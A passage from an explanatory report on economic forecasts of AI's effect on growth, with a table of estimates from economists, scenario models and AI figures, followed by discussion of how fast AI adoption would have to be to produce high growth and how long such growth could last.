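| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | Productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, like computing | 2026 | 2100 | World GDP per capita | 0.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, like industry | 2026 | 2100 | World GDP per capita | 2.3 |
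| Haskel, United States | 2026 | Long run | Labour productivity | up to 1 |
| **Scenario model** | | | | |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2026 | Year to 2030 | GDP | 0.4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2026 | Year to 2030 | GDP | 3.4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2026 | Year to 2030 | GDP | 13.4 |
| **Judgement** | | | | |
| Economists, overall | 2025–26 | 2045–49 | GDP | 0.5 |
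| Economists, rapid AI progress | 2025–26 | 2045–49 | GDP | 1.5 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 2025–26 | 2045–49 | GDP | 3.3 |
| Levanon | 2026 | To 2031 | GDP | 1–2 |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | 10–15 years | GDP | 2–3 |
| Amodei | 2026 | Not stated | GDP | 8–13 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Decade ahead | GDP | 28 or more |
| Threshold of the 2026 bet | 2026 | Any one year to 2033 | GDP per capita | 13 |

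Most of the task-based and historical forecasts are close to the benchmark or below it. Growth can far exceed the benchmark only if AI spreads very quickly. In the substantial scenario, AI's share of all work rises from about 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 12 per cent in early 2030, and in the extreme scenario it reaches 30 per cent. Growth in Amodei's range would require something like the extreme scenario, including its investment boom. For growth of 30 per cent, AI would probably have to take over most physical work too.

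Moll and Imas's baseline has slower growth than these forecasts, but the growth lasts longer. At 4.5 per cent a year for 15 years, GDP would end up about 44 per cent above a 2 per cent trend, a larger gain than the extreme scenario produces by 2030. AI would have to keep adding more than twice the historical benchmark every year until the early 2040s.

Even in the extreme scenario, faster growth might not last. It comes from AI taking over more cognitive work, which must stop when none is left. If AI eventually did all cognitive work with the productivity gain assumed for 2030, and investment caught up fully, output per worker in Korinek and colleagues' equations would level off at about 3.6 times what it would have been without AI. At the growth rate of 2030, the economy would reach that level by about 2037. Growth could last longer if AI kept getting better at each task, moved into physical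 work or sped up research.

Some forecasters expect the same pattern on a much smaller scale. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection, which Karger and colleagues cite, AI raises GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075, and adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run. In the Dallas Fed's main AI scenario, income per person grows by about 2.1 per cent a year for a decade, compared with 1.9 per cent without AI. Moneywise calculates that this would leave each American about $2,900 a year better off by 2050.

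Few forecasts extend far enough to be much help in judging whether there will be a lasting break from past growth. One that does is the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 per cent growth for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues compare it with two published projections of 1.3 and 1.6 per cent for those years, which are lower mostly because they are based on slow growth in the workforce. The economists' forecast is about one percentage point higher, as much as industrialisation added to growth in Britain. But American growth averaged 2.4 per cent in the five years to 2025, so some of the economists may have just assumed that recent growth would continue.
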